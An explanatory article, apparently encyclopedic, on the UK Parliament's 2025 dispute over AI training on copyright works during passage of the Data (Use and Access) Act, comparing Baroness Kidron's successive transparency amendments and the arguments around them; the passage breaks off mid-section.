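# The House of Lords dispute over AI and copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

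## Why did a dispute about AI training arise in a data bill?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a United Kingdom statute on the sharing and protection of data. It became law on 19 June 2025 after a long dispute between the two Houses of Parliament over the use of copyright works to train artificial intelligence, a subject that was not in the original bill. Between January and June 2025, the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, voted five times for amendments on the subject. Most of them would have made AI companies disclose which works they train on. The House of Commons, where the Labour government had a large majority, rejected them all. The Act instead requires ministers to publish an economic impact assessment, a report and a progress statement.

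Peers brought copyright into the data bill because they objected to a separate government plan on AI and copyright, and the bill was the legislation in front of them. To understand their objection, readers need to know roughly how developers train a model and what the law lets them copy in the process.

### Training means copying

A generative AI model, which produces text or pictures on request, learns from examples. A developer first collects these into a dataset, often with a web crawler, which is software that automatically visits websites and copies what it finds. Training software then compares the model's guesses, such as the next word of a sentence, with the original material and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make later guesses more accurate. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the UK government's consultation paper, gives the example of an image generator, which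 may learn from billions of pictures with descriptive keywords attached.

Copyright matters most when training data is collected, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets the owner of a work authorise or forbid copying. A company that copies a novel into a dataset in Britain therefore needs the owner's permission, normally a licence, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. A finished model can also infringe copyright if it reproduces a substantial part of a work, but the peers who took up the issue cared mostly about the material used for training.

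British law has a narrow text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which Parliament added in 2014, allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided that the "sole purpose" is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement. A university linguist can rely on it to count idioms across ten thousand novels in the library's subscription, but a company can't use it to build a chatbot for sale. The University of Sheffield, in its guidance *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, warns researchers that the exception does not cover any purpose that makes a profit, directly or indirectly. The law firm Bristows, in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), thought this narrowness put the country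 at a competitive disadvantage, and AI developers had been telling ministers roughly the same thing.

Copyright law applies where the copying happens, and according to the UK government, the leading developers do not train their models in the UK. Some developers argued that their training abroad was outside British jurisdiction, and that existing exceptions covered any training they did in the UK. Copyright owners rejected both arguments. The picture agency Getty Images was then suing the developer Stability AI in the High Court, and ministers expected the courts to take several years to settle the question.

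In late 2024 ministers were calling the law "disputed", while their critics called it perfectly clear. The critics had the stronger case on training inside the UK, because the government itself wrote in its paper that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies. The real uncertainty was about where a given company had done its copying and how an author could find out.

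### The consultation of December 2024

Labour inherited the problem. The previous, Conservative government consulted in 2021 and then decided on a broad exception for any commercial purpose, with no way for copyright owners to opt out, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya recounts in *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It dropped that plan and tried to get the creative industries and the AI companies to agree a voluntary code, but gave up in 2024 when the two sides could not agree. Labour took office that July. In October, the minister Feryal Clark said the government would resolve the stand-off by the end of the year.

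The UK government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 and closed it on 25 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, was in charge. The government had three objectives: to give copyright owners control over their works and the ability to charge for them, to give AI developers easy and lawful access to large volumes of material, and to let everyone see more of what went into the models. It then set out four options.

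One option was to leave the law unchanged. Ministers disliked this because copyright owners would still struggle to enforce their rights, and AI developers, especially small firms, would still face legal risk.

Another option was for Parliament to require an express licence for all training on copyright works, and to stop firms that sell services in Britain from avoiding the rule by training abroad. In principle, this gave copyright owners the most. The government feared that developers would move their investment to countries with looser rules, that some of the most capable models might never be released in Britain, and that licensing might not even increase.

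A broad exception would have let anyone mine copyright works for any purpose, with few or no restrictions. The paper cited Singapore, which has an express exception of this type, and the United States, where mining may be lawful if it counts as "fair use". Ministers thought a broad exception would help AI investment, but not enough to justify leaving owners unable to control the use of their works or charge for it. They also doubted that such a wide exception would comply with the UK's treaty obligations.

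The government preferred a fourth course, an opt-out exception. Developers could copy any work to which they had lawful access, including anything on the open web, for commercial purposes as well as research, unless the owner had reserved the right. An owner who had done so could still refuse or sell a licence. The model was Article 4 of the European Union's copyright directive of 2019. Ministers attached two conditions and said they would not introduce the exception without them: developers would have to be transparent about the works they trained on, and owners would need simple technical means of reserving their rights. (In March 2026 the government gave up this preference, for reasons that belong to a later part of the story.)

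The second condition was hard to meet, as the government largely acknowledged in its consultation paper. The most common way to keep crawlers out is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists what automated visitors may and may not fetch. Over half of news publishers were already using it against the main AI crawlers. But it applies to a whole site rather than a single work, cannot distinguish a crawler that builds a search index from one that gathers training data, and does not cover copies of the same work on other people's sites. The government also admitted that the European opt-out had been inconsistent in practice and that nobody yet knew how much licensing it had produced.

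None of the four options kept the existing law and added a duty on developers to disclose what they had copied. Transparency came with the opt-out exception, so copyright owners would have to accept the exception to get it. The peers' campaign arose largely from this omission.

### A bill about something else

The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords in October 2024, two months before the consultation opened. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister in both the business and the science departments, was responsible for steering it through. At second reading, the first general debate on a bill, she described its eight parts in order. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) reproduces her speech from Hansard, the official record of debates.

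The bill's eight parts covered a mix of subjects, but not copyright. The opening parts provided for "smart data" schemes, under which customers can have a company pass their information to a rival or an adviser, and for a trust mark for digital identity services. Another part gave a legal basis to a digital map of the country's underground pipes and cables. The bill also allowed digital registers of births and deaths, revised the rules on personal data and automated decisions, and replaced the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, with a new commission. Other clauses covered NHS information standards, smart meters and researchers' access to data from online platforms. Jones put the economic benefit at £10 billion over ten years.

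Much of the dispute carried over from an earlier bill, the Conservatives' Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was going through Parliament when the general election of July 2024 cut it short. Peers had already tried to use that bill against scraping. Baroness Kidron and others had proposed an amendment to reverse the default in robots.txt, so that crawlers would have to stay out of a site unless its owner let them in. Labour, then in opposition, put its name to the amendment. When Labour brought back the data bill without it, the amendment's supporters felt they were owed an explanation.

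Kidron led them. She is a crossbench peer, a member of the Lords who belongs to no party group, and she directed films for thirty years before entering the House. Her husband writes for film, theatre and opera. In Parliament she was better known for her work on children's safety online, and she chaired the 5Rights Foundation, a charity in that field. She knew data legislation well. At second reading on 19 November 2024, in the speech that opens Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), she asked why the government had produced "a data Bill that is silent on data scraping", given that the creative industries were worth £126 billion a year and employed 2.4 million people.

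Lawyers treat data protection and copyright as separate subjects, since one concerns information about people and the other concerns works that people have made. But web crawlers collect photographs, newspaper articles and email addresses into the same dataset, so a bill intended to make data easier to use was almost bound to be challenged over whose data it was. The Earl of Clancarty, a crossbencher and visual artist, said in December that copyright concerns should be part of any bill on access to data.

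Peers also had no AI bill in which to raise the issue. They had expected one, but the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *DUA (Lipa) Second Reading* that none had appeared in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislation for the session. The government had promised to introduce rules for the most powerful AI systems later. Kidron believed ministers were holding the AI bill back until they knew what the new American administration wanted.

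### November: "What are their plans?"

At second reading, the complaint came from the government's own party as well as its opponents. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, called the scraping of copyright works theft on a mass scale. As the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI concerns punctuate UK data bill debate*, he asked why ministers were not doing more to stop it, "and if not in this Bill, what are their plans?"

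Jones began her answer with data protection law, which requires anyone who scrapes personal data to do so fairly, lawfully and transparently. That does little for novelists, because their books are not personal data. Stevenson interrupted to ask about the companies whose intellectual property the crawlers were taking, and interrupted again after Jones spoke of working closely with stakeholders. Kidron said the data regulator had suggested that scrapers ought to tell the owners of the works, but the owners had no idea that anyone was scraping their works. Jones promised to write with more detail and said that Clark and another minister, Chris Bryant, were working together on a proposal about intellectual property.

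Lawyers at Pinsent Masons did not expect the bill to settle the question of AI and copyright. Sarah Cameron thought it had been optimistic to look to the bill for an answer on web scraping, and Malcolm Dowden thought the government's Commons majority would keep amendments to a minimum. Dowden was right about the majority, but neither lawyer foresaw how many times the Lords would send the question back to the Commons.

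### A clause that might have mattered by accident

After second reading, the bill went to Grand Committee, where peers examine the text clause by clause outside the main chamber. On 10 December 2024 they reached clause 67, which defined scientific research in data protection law as including commercial research.

Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher with a background in the visual arts, worried about how this would affect section 29A of the copyright act, which covers only research for a non-commercial purpose. If another statute declared that research could be a commercial activity, an AI company might argue that the copyright exception had widened too. He moved an amendment to find out whether it could. In his speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), he reminded the Committee that the Conservatives' attempt to extend section 29A to commercial mining had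 collapsed because they had made the decision without proper evidence. He did not want a data bill to bring about the same extension as a side effect.

The worry was a little far-fetched, since a definition written for data protection law does not ordinarily change the meaning of a copyright statute. Freyberg seems to have partly recognised this. He called his a probing amendment, the usual term for one that a peer moves to get a minister's answer on the record, and he withdrew it once Jones had assured him that the bill did not change the copyright act. Still, the exchange put copyright on the Committee's agenda, and the minister made another promise. Jones said that something on copyright would be coming in the "very, very, very near future".

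### The day after the consultation

The government published its consultation seven days later, on 17 December. The Committee was due to hold its final sitting the next day, and Kidron had already tabled three amendments for it, with the support of Stevenson, Freyberg and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. They would have required ministers to make regulations on how crawlers and AI models must comply with copyright law, on who operates a crawler and why, and on which works it has taken. Peers therefore debated how to enforce the existing law a day after the government had proposed changing it.

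In a scathing speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, Kidron said an official at the technical briefing had conceded that "rights reservation is a synonym for opt out". She asked whether shopkeepers should have to opt out of shoplifters. She also complained that the paper contained no option of keeping the current law and making it workable through transparency. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, replied that existing copyright law was among the options. Kidron thanked him and said she would look at it. He was right that owners could ask for the law to stay as it was, but that option did not include the transparency she had also asked for.

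Many of the speakers had a personal stake in the issue and said so. Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 18th Dec 2024* (2024) shows an unusual number of working artists and copyright owners on the Committee. Viscount Colville of Culross produced television programmes, and Lord Hampton had spent 25 years as a professional photographer. Lord Lucas, a Conservative, owned the copyright in the *Good Schools Guide*. He was sure from talking to Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that it had absorbed the guide's paywalled contents, but he did not know whom to pursue. Clement-Jones cited the *Financial Times*, which had searched the index of Books3, a dataset of pirated books, and found more than 85 titles by 33 members of the House of Lords.

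This gave the debate much first-hand detail but also made it one-sided, since no backbencher put the AI developers' case. The awkward questions came from peers on Kidron's side. Lord Faulks, who chaired the press regulator IPSO and backed the amendments, asked how people could get redress when litigation cost so much. Clement-Jones admitted that the amendments did not set out any enforcement and that "a little extra work" remained. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservative front bench, welcomed the amendments and said of the opt-out plan that "so far it is not landing well". But he doubted that any British rule could reach a developer that did its copying abroad. He also pointed out that robots.txt is more a request than an enforceable agreement, and that a crawler can ignore it.

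Vallance asked the Committee to let the consultation run, saying it covered the subjects of Kidron's amendments, including measures to show copyright owners whether developers were using their work. Kidron asked whether he accepted that what was happening was theft. He would not call it that, saying it was unclear "what the rights are and how they are being protected" and that this needed to be resolved. Kidron noted that people in the room were shaking their heads, and argued that an AI that can write the opening chapter of a Stephen King novel on request has absorbed one.

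She then withdrew her amendment. The Lords do not hold votes in Grand Committee, so she gave up no chance of a vote by doing so. They can vote at the next stage, report, which Lord Holmes of Richmond said in *Data (Use and Access) Bill* would be on 21 January 2025. The consultation would not close for another five weeks, and ministers would then need time to read the responses and decide what to do. If peers waited for the government's answer, they would miss their chance to amend the data bill, with no AI bill in sight to amend instead.

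## What would the peers' amendments have required of AI companies?

Baroness Kidron and her allies drafted five versions of a training transparency rule between January and June 2025. The January version would have put detailed duties on AI developers and given authors a right to sue. The version that peers were voting for in early June would have required a minister to publish a draft bill. Most of the changes in between answered objections from the government or the Commons. The proposals weakened unevenly. Individual authors lost the most in the first rewrite, and later versions sometimes restored provisions that earlier ones had dropped.

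The Lords voted for four of the five versions, and voted for one of those, amendment 49F, a second time after the Commons rejected it. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbench peer and composer, proposed the fifth, amendment 49U, which never became part of the bill.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the amendments. A novelist in Leeds correctly suspects that an American company trained its chatbot on her book. The company trained it in the United States in 2024, using a copy from a pirate archive, and now has many British subscribers. The dates in this example assume that the bill became law in June 2025, as it did, and that ministers took all the time each version allowed.

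### The January package

The package had six amendments, numbered 44A and 61 to 65 in the House of Lords' *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025). The main four, 61 to 64, would have bound companies indirectly, by requiring the Secretary of State to make regulations (laws that ministers write under powers in an Act). The Secretary of State would have had to put drafts before Parliament within six months of the bill becoming law, and both Houses would have had to approve them under the affirmative procedure.

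The regulations would have applied to operators of web crawlers and "general-purpose" AI models whose services had links with the United Kingdom. The test for these links came from the Online Safety Act 2023. HSF Kramer explained that a service meets the test if it has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. The firm also noted that the amendments did not define a general-purpose model.

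Amendment 61 had the widest reach. It would have made these operators comply with UK copyright law wherever they did their copying, at every stage from data collection to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a finished model looks up documents while it answers. The explanatory note described the amendments as clarifying a requirement to observe UK law, but this one went further. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, so a company can copy a novel in Oregon without permission and still comply with the 1988 Act. For amendment 61 to have any effect, the regulations would have had to treat foreign copying as if it had happened in Britain. Ministers could have done this, because the amendment let them include "any such provision as might be made by Act of Parliament".

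Amendment 62 would have required operators of crawlers to name each crawler and the legal entity behind it, explain its purpose, list the companies that received its data and give copyright owners a single contact for complaints. They would also have had to run separate crawlers for search engines, training and retrieval. Owners could not make that distinction with robots.txt alone. A newspaper could then have blocked the training crawler and stayed in the search results, and operators would have had to ensure that blocking it did not make the newspaper's articles harder to find.

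Amendment 63 would have required companies to disclose the web addresses their crawlers had visited, the text and data they had used in training, where it came from, how they got it, when they collected it, and enough information to identify individual works. They would have had to update this information monthly and publish it so that copyright owners could get access on request. The amendment covered training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks) but not retrieval, which amendments 61 and 62 both mentioned.

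Lord Vallance objected that the amendments overlooked the fact that "web crawling is not the only way AI models are trained" (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2025). This was a fair criticism of amendment 62 but wrong about amendment 63, which covered the data in a model however the company had obtained it, including from third parties.

Amendment 64 would have made the Information Commission, the new data protection regulator, responsible for enforcement. The Commission could have demanded information from a company, inspected its premises and records, ordered it to comply and fined it. The largest fine would have been the higher maximum in the Data Protection Act 2018, which for a company is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Copyright owners could also have sued a company that failed to comply, for damages or for an injunction (a court order to do something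 or stop doing it). Both the Commission's powers and the right to sue would have applied to companies abroad. They covered only the duties in amendments 62 and 63, so the Commission could not have fined anyone for infringing copyright.

The other two amendments were minor. Amendment 44A would have required the Commission to assess its own enforcement work in its report to Parliament. Peers voted on this amendment because it came first in the bill, and the others then went into the bill with it. Amendment 65 would have given the government 18 months to review technical ways of preventing and detecting unauthorised scraping and to issue guidance on them.

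Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, proposed a rival amendment in the same group. Amendment 75 would have kept almost all of the Act, including its reforms to birth registers and smart meters, from taking effect until the government published a technical standard for a digital watermark, a machine-readable mark to identify licensed material. Camrose offered not to move the amendment if Vallance promised a plan for such a standard.

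Kidron told the House that her amendments could protect the creative industries' income "in a matter of weeks". This was optimistic, because the amendments allowed six months just for drafting the regulations. The drafts were due by December 2025 and needed approval from both Houses, so the novelist could have started looking for her book in early 2026. On request, she would have seen where and when the company got its data, in enough detail to find her own book. If the company published nothing, she could have complained to the Commission or asked a court to order disclosure. Damages would have been harder to get, since she would have had to show what she lost through the company's failure to disclose, separately from what she lost through its copying. She could also have sued in Britain over the copying in America if the regulations under amendment 61 had worked as its drafters wanted,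 but no later version offered her this option.

### The first rewrite

After the Commons removed the package from the bill, Kidron returned on 12 May with amendment 49B, a single clause in place of the previous five. In her speech, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), she called it a "slimmer version" of the package that covered the same issues. The House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* contains the text of 49B and every later version.

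Amendment 49B used terms from the part of the bill on smart data. It applied to any "trader" whose service had links with the United Kingdom and included making an AI model available, whether or not the model was general-purpose. It also applied to "data holders", businesses that processed such a trader's data, which could have included a contractor that prepared datasets.

Ministers would have had to make these companies publish "business data" about the text and data in their models, and this time the wording covered retrieval-augmented generation as well as training. The most useful provision for authors required "an effective mechanism" for copyright owners to identify all of their own works in the data. Companies would also have had to name their crawlers (now "bots") and state each one's purpose and the legal entity responsible for it. 49B relied on the bill's existing enforcement powers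 for smart data schemes, including investigations and financial penalties.

The new clause covered less than Kidron claimed when she said it covered the same ground. It dropped the duty to follow UK copyright law when copying abroad and the owner's right to sue over a failure to disclose. It also dropped the requirements for companies to run separate crawlers, protect search rankings, provide a contact for complaints and reveal who received scraped data. Ministers would have decided how often companies updated the information, instead of having to require monthly updates. Kidron presented the 12-month deadline for draft regulations as a strength of the new clause. It was an improvement on the government's plans, which had no date for legislation, but the January deadline had been six months.

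Vallance had worried in January about disproportionate burdens on small businesses. As a concession to critics of the package, a new provision in Amendment 49B would have let ministers adapt the rules for small companies. Camrose, who had been concerned about the drafting of the earlier amendments, welcomed the change when he announced that his party would now support Kidron. Ministers could also have treated UK-registered companies differently from foreign ones. Kidron described this as a provision for AI companies headquartered in Britain, but the wording was broader, because a British subsidiary of an American developer is also UK-registered.

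Under 49B, ministers would have had until June 2026 to produce draft regulations. Once these were in force, the novelist could have checked the company's data for her book. If there was no working way to check, she could have asked the enforcing authority to act. If she found the book, she would have known that the company had copied it, but her case in Britain would still have been weak because the company did the copying in the United States. Her evidence might have been more useful in an American court, where the dispute would have been over whether American law allowed the use.

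### Regulations after the report

The Commons rejected amendment 49B on the ground that it would cost public money, so Kidron made enforcement, the part most likely to do so, optional. Under amendment 49D, which she moved on 19 May, the regulations "may" provide for enforcement. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), she told peers that the government would be free to decide, so the amendment contained no financial commitment on enforcement.

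This version of the amendment reduced the disclosure duty to two items. Traders would have had to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" to let them identify the use of their works and how the trader had accessed them. The duty covered the same stages as before, from the earliest training to retrieval. The amendment dropped the rules on bots and the separate duty on data holders. Kidron said that an eminent lawyer had drafted it with help from the Public Bill Office, the Lords staff who advise on such texts.

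49D would also have required companies to provide the information to copyright owners, rather than publish it as 49B had proposed. Developers were resisting disclosure as a threat to their trade secrets, and in January Lord Freyberg had suggested that they could show their records in confidence to organisations representing creators. This change would have let ministers design such a system.

Kidron also gave way on timing. The government had added a requirement to the bill that it report on the use of copyright works in AI development within 12 months of the bill becoming law. Kidron accepted that the details could be worked out in that report, and asked for draft regulations within six months of its publication, and so no later than 18 months after the bill became law.

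Baroness Jones replied that an 18-month wait was not an instant solution either. She also said that transparency rules would need effective enforcement. This was an odd objection, because the government would have written the regulations under 49D and could have included as much enforcement as it liked.

A novelist whose book an AI company had taken from a pirate archive and used might have had to wait until December 2026 even for draft regulations. Once the regulations were in force, the company would have had to give her the information to establish both facts. If it ignored her, her options would have depended on whether ministers had added penalties.

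### A draft bill instead of a duty

By 2 June, AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue" in the bill, according to the opening speech in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Kidron's next attempt, amendment 49F, would have imposed duties only on the government, and none on AI companies.

Within three months of publishing its report, the government would have had to make a statement to the House of Commons on copyright infringement by AI companies and their data suppliers, in Britain and overseas. The Secretary of State would have had to estimate the scale of the infringement and its effect on the economy and copyright owners. The statement would also have had to address whether infringement gave foreign firms an unfair advantage over small British AI companies, and whether existing powers were enough to stop it. On the same day, the government would have had to publish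 a draft bill on transparency for committees of both Houses to examine.

The specification for this draft bill was in some ways tougher than 49D. The bill had to include enforcement and make companies identify the works they had used, how they got them, and the third parties that supplied their data. Ministers could also have added a requirement to give information that would help copyright owners work out a company's legal basis for using their works.

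But a draft bill is not binding, and 49F did not oblige ministers to introduce it as legislation. The government could have published one, listened to the committees and taken it no further. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) covers the second vote on 49F, on 4 June, when Kidron described what she was still asking for as "a timeline or a legislative vehicle for transparency". The amendment provided a timeline only as far as a draft bill.

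This version also dropped the power to make regulations. On 11 June, Lord Forsyth of Drumlean, a Conservative, asked Jones why the government would not take a power that it could choose to use later. She answered that its existing powers were sufficient. Five days later, Jones (2025) corrected this in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, writing that no statute gave ministers a power to make transparency regulations, but that they could bring a new bill to Parliament. Any of the earlier versions would have put that power in the Act.

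The novelist would have learned nothing about her own book from amendment 49F, because requiring the company to disclose anything would have taken another Act. By September 2026 she could have read the Secretary of State's view of how much infringement was occurring, and she could have sent her suspicions to the committees examining the draft bill.

### Lord Berkeley's alternative

Before the vote on 4 June, Kidron had promised to accept whatever the Commons did next. When the Commons rejected 49F again, Berkeley took over with what he called "a slightly different tack". His amendment 49U, which he explained on 11 June (Hansard, *Commons Amendments*), would have added a new section, 21A, to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 instead of requiring regulations, reports and draft bills.

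Section 21A would have required anyone who used copyright works to train an AI model for a service with UK links to publish a statement identifying the works and how they had accessed them. "Training" again included retrieval and any other data input. Works that the person had a licence to use would have been exempt. Berkeley thought the exemption would spare ethical companies a burden and give the rest a strong incentive to buy licences, since a company that had licences for everything it used would have nothing to publish.

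Freyberg supported him with a precedent. He said existing regulations already require users of copyright works to tell collecting societies, which gather royalties on behalf of creators, what they have used. The comparison is loose, because those returns mostly help the societies share out money that users are paying, whereas 49U would have required a list only from companies that did not pay.

Berkeley wanted owners to enforce the duty themselves, which would require no public money and avoid the Commons' objection to the earlier amendments. He pointed out that people enforce the 1988 Act through private lawsuits. Those lawsuits are for infringement, however, and 49U did not make withholding the statement an infringement or give owners a right to sue over it. Amendment 64 had expressly given them that right. A court might have read such a right into section 21A, but an author would have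 had to pay lawyers to test this.

The text also set no deadline for the first statement and no interval for updates. Section 21A had no start date of its own, so under the bill's general rule ministers would have chosen when it took effect, and a government that disliked it could have delayed. The duty fell on a person who "uses" copyright works in training, and companies could have argued that the present tense excluded models they had finished before the law changed.

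This last point could have excluded the novelist, whose book was used to train a model in 2024. If the section did cover her case, she could have looked for her title in a public document without asking permission. Its absence would have been hard to interpret, since her publisher might have licensed the book without telling her. If she had found it, she would have had written evidence from the company, but suing over copying that took place in America would have been as difficult as before.

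The main terms of the five versions were as follows.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they disclose | To whom | By when | Who enforces it | What ministers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January package (44A, 61–65) | Operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with UK links | Crawlers' names, owners, purposes and data recipients; web addresses; data sources; individual works; collection dates | Copyright owners on request; crawler details on an accessible platform | Draft regulations within 6 months of the Act; monthly updates once in force | Information Commission; owners can sue | Form of publication; appeals |
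| 49B | Traders making any AI model available with UK links, and holders of their data | Text and data used; a way for owners to find their works; bots' names, owners and purposes | Copyright owners | Draft regulations within 12 months of the Act | Authorities using the bill's smart data powers, including fines | Exact data; form and frequency; rules for small and UK-registered firms |
| 49D | Traders making any AI model available with UK links | Use of the owner's works; means of access | Copyright owners | Draft regulations within 6 months of the government's report | Nobody, unless ministers provide for it | Enforcement; most of the detail; rules for small and UK-registered firms |
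| 49F | The government; companies only if a later Act follows | In the draft bill: use of works, means of access, data suppliers | Copyright owners, under the later Act | Statement and draft bill within 3 months of the report | The draft bill must provide for it | Whether to introduce the bill |
| 49U | Anyone training a model on copyright works for a service with UK links | Unlicensed works used; means of access | The public | No date in the text | Owners, through the courts, if the courts allow it | When the section takes effect |

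### Could companies have identified individual works?

All of these schemes depended on a company being able to tell an author whether a particular work was in its data. Camrose said in January that the size of training datasets made this extremely challenging. Viscount Colville, who supported Kidron, reported that the companies say they often cannot identify where their data came from because they use so much of it. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to 49B partly because developers would have to disclose "all individual works". *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, quotes her as arguing that this would limit access to data and defeat the purpose of the bill.

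AI companies could easily list web addresses, because crawlers can log the pages they visit, but an address does not show whose work was on the page. A full catalogue of works would be far harder to compile. Copyright in Britain arises without registration, so a dataset from the open web contains millions of copyright works, including blog posts, holiday photographs and forum comments, many of them untitled. Read literally, 49U required such a catalogue, omitting only the licensed works.

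A search tool is much more practical. If a company still has its dataset, software can search it for a sentence from the novelist's book, even if the company has never heard of her. The "effective mechanism" in 49B could have been such a tool, and 49B was probably the best of the five drafts on this point. The tool would have made some mistakes, since a matching paragraph might come from a review that quoted the book, and pictures and recordings are harder to match than text, especially after someone has cropped or compressed them.

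Searching the text can also find some works that a developer has tried to conceal. Colville described an American lawsuit which alleged that Meta had used Library Genesis, a website of pirated books, to develop its Llama model. The lawsuit also alleged that an employee had suggested deleting the lines in each file that contained "ISBN", "copyright" or "all rights reserved". If those lines were deleted, a catalogue that relied on them would miss the books, but a search for a book's opening sentence would still find it.

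Baroness Harding, a Conservative, was confident that developers could comply with the amendments. The chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer in the news during the January debate, would not answer questions about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and she took this as a sign that companies can control what is in their models when they want to. This is weak evidence, because a developer can train a finished model to avoid a subject, or filter its answers, without having any record of the documents it was trained on.

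Poor record-keeping was the bigger danger, because no version of the amendments expressly required developers to keep their training data, or even a list of it. In the debate on 11 June, Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, called for a duty to keep accurate records, but 49U did not contain one. Ministers might have been able to write such a duty into regulations under the January package or 49B. But if a company had deleted its dataset before the regulations took effect, the novelist would have had nothing to search.

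### Reaching companies abroad

The test for links with the United Kingdom depends on a company's users, not on where it has its offices or trains its models. The American company that trained on a pirated copy of the novelist's book would easily have met it. The word "significant" would have caused some arguments, because none of the amendments attached a number to it. A foreign start-up with a few hundred British users and no British marketing would probably have failed the test, even if it had trained on the same pirated copy.

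The test works less well when one company trains a model and another offers it to the public. Some developers release their models for anyone to download. A British firm that put such a model on its website would have been a trader making an AI model available under 49B or 49D, and would have owed authors information about training data it had never seen. Berkeley's version avoided this by placing the duty on whoever trained the model. But it applied only to training "for the purposes of a service" with UK links, and a developer that releases a model and runs no service could have said it had no such service in mind.

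Disclosure would also not have been enough by itself to give creators redress. Camrose said in January that enforcing copyright means establishing whether a model used a given work and in which country the use took place. The disclosure duties dealt with the first question. Amendment 61 would have made the second largely irrelevant, and Press Gazette reported on the basis of this amendment that AI companies would be subject to UK copyright law wherever they were based. Lord Clement-Jones argued that British start-ups would otherwise be at a disadvantage against rivals that could train in another country. No version after January required companies to say where they had copied works. Camrose's amendment 46A, proposed in May, would only have added the overseas use of creators' works to the subjects of the government's report.

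Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Britain is difficult, so the authorities would have had to rely partly on the company's wish to keep its British customers. Vallance warned that if the UK adopted the strictest copyright rules in the world, models from other countries "would no longer be available here". He was defending the government's wider policy and gave no example of a developer that had threatened to leave. But a developer could have lawfully avoided the disclosure duties by withdrawing. A company with no British users and no plans to attract any does not have links with the United Kingdom, so it would not have had to answer the novelist's questions about her book.

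## What were the arguments for and against compulsory disclosure?

By May 2025 ministers agreed with Baroness Kidron that AI developers should disclose what they train on. Chris Bryant, who handled the bill in the Commons, said on 14 May that "we all agree that we should introduce transparency measures". Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, quoted this to the government on 19 May, according to a debate transcript republished by the website Westminster Brief. Baroness Jones told peers the same day that payment depended on licensing, which in turn depended on transparency.

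Much of the disagreement was about whether Parliament should impose a disclosure duty in this bill, before dealing with other AI and copyright issues. The two sides also disputed facts, such as whether companies could comply without revealing trade secrets and whether they would take their business elsewhere. They differed on values too, because Kidron wanted the government to protect the creative industries' property, while ministers wanted to balance the interests of the creative and AI industries.

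### Copying that owners cannot see

Kidron's main argument, which she and her allies repeated for months, was that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". Copyright owners mostly have to enforce their rights themselves, by suing. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, Bryant accepted this on 3 June, when he told MPs that enforcing the law was traditionally a job for the courts, not governments.

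A copyright owner who sues has to say who copied what. If a market trader sells pirated DVDs, the film company can buy one and see what was copied. But a chatbot that discusses a novel fluently may have been trained on the novel or on reviews of it, and the novelist can't tell which by asking it questions.

Ministers usually answered that the bill did not touch copyright. Bryant said in the 14 May debate that the law would be the same the next day if MPs rejected Kidron's amendment (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 22 May, Peter Kyle challenged an MP to read out any clause that damaged either industry. Ministers were right about the text, and some of the bill's critics were wrong, including the deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, who had told the Lords on 12 May that passing the bill without the amendment amounted to "legalising theft" (Westminster Brief).

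Kidron agreed that the law was unchanged but called this "precisely the problem" in her closing speech of 19 May, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Her complaint was that if owners could not enforce their rights before the bill, they would not be able to after it either.

The Earl of Devon, a crossbencher, had a better objection. He supported the aims of the amendments but thought they "would not strictly be necessary if we could just be patient". He said in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that copyright law had worked for over 300 years and could work here too. His argument has some merit, since courts can order a company to hand over documents, and lawsuits do reveal copying.

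But an owner needs some evidence to start a case and a lot of money to see it through. Jones herself said on 19 May that the government was sympathetic to the argument that going to court is different for an individual than for a large creative business. A freelance illustrator usually can't sustain a long case the way a picture agency can. English law also normally gives an owner only six years from the infringement to sue, so someone who learns of the copying late may have little time left.

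### Finding buyers

Supporters also expected disclosure to create a market, because a company that can copy a book without anyone noticing has little reason to pay for it. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats on 2 June, called transparency "the necessary foundation for a functioning licensing market", according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Commons culture committee, told Bryant that some developers were "feigning licensing negotiations" with the owners whose works they were scraping.

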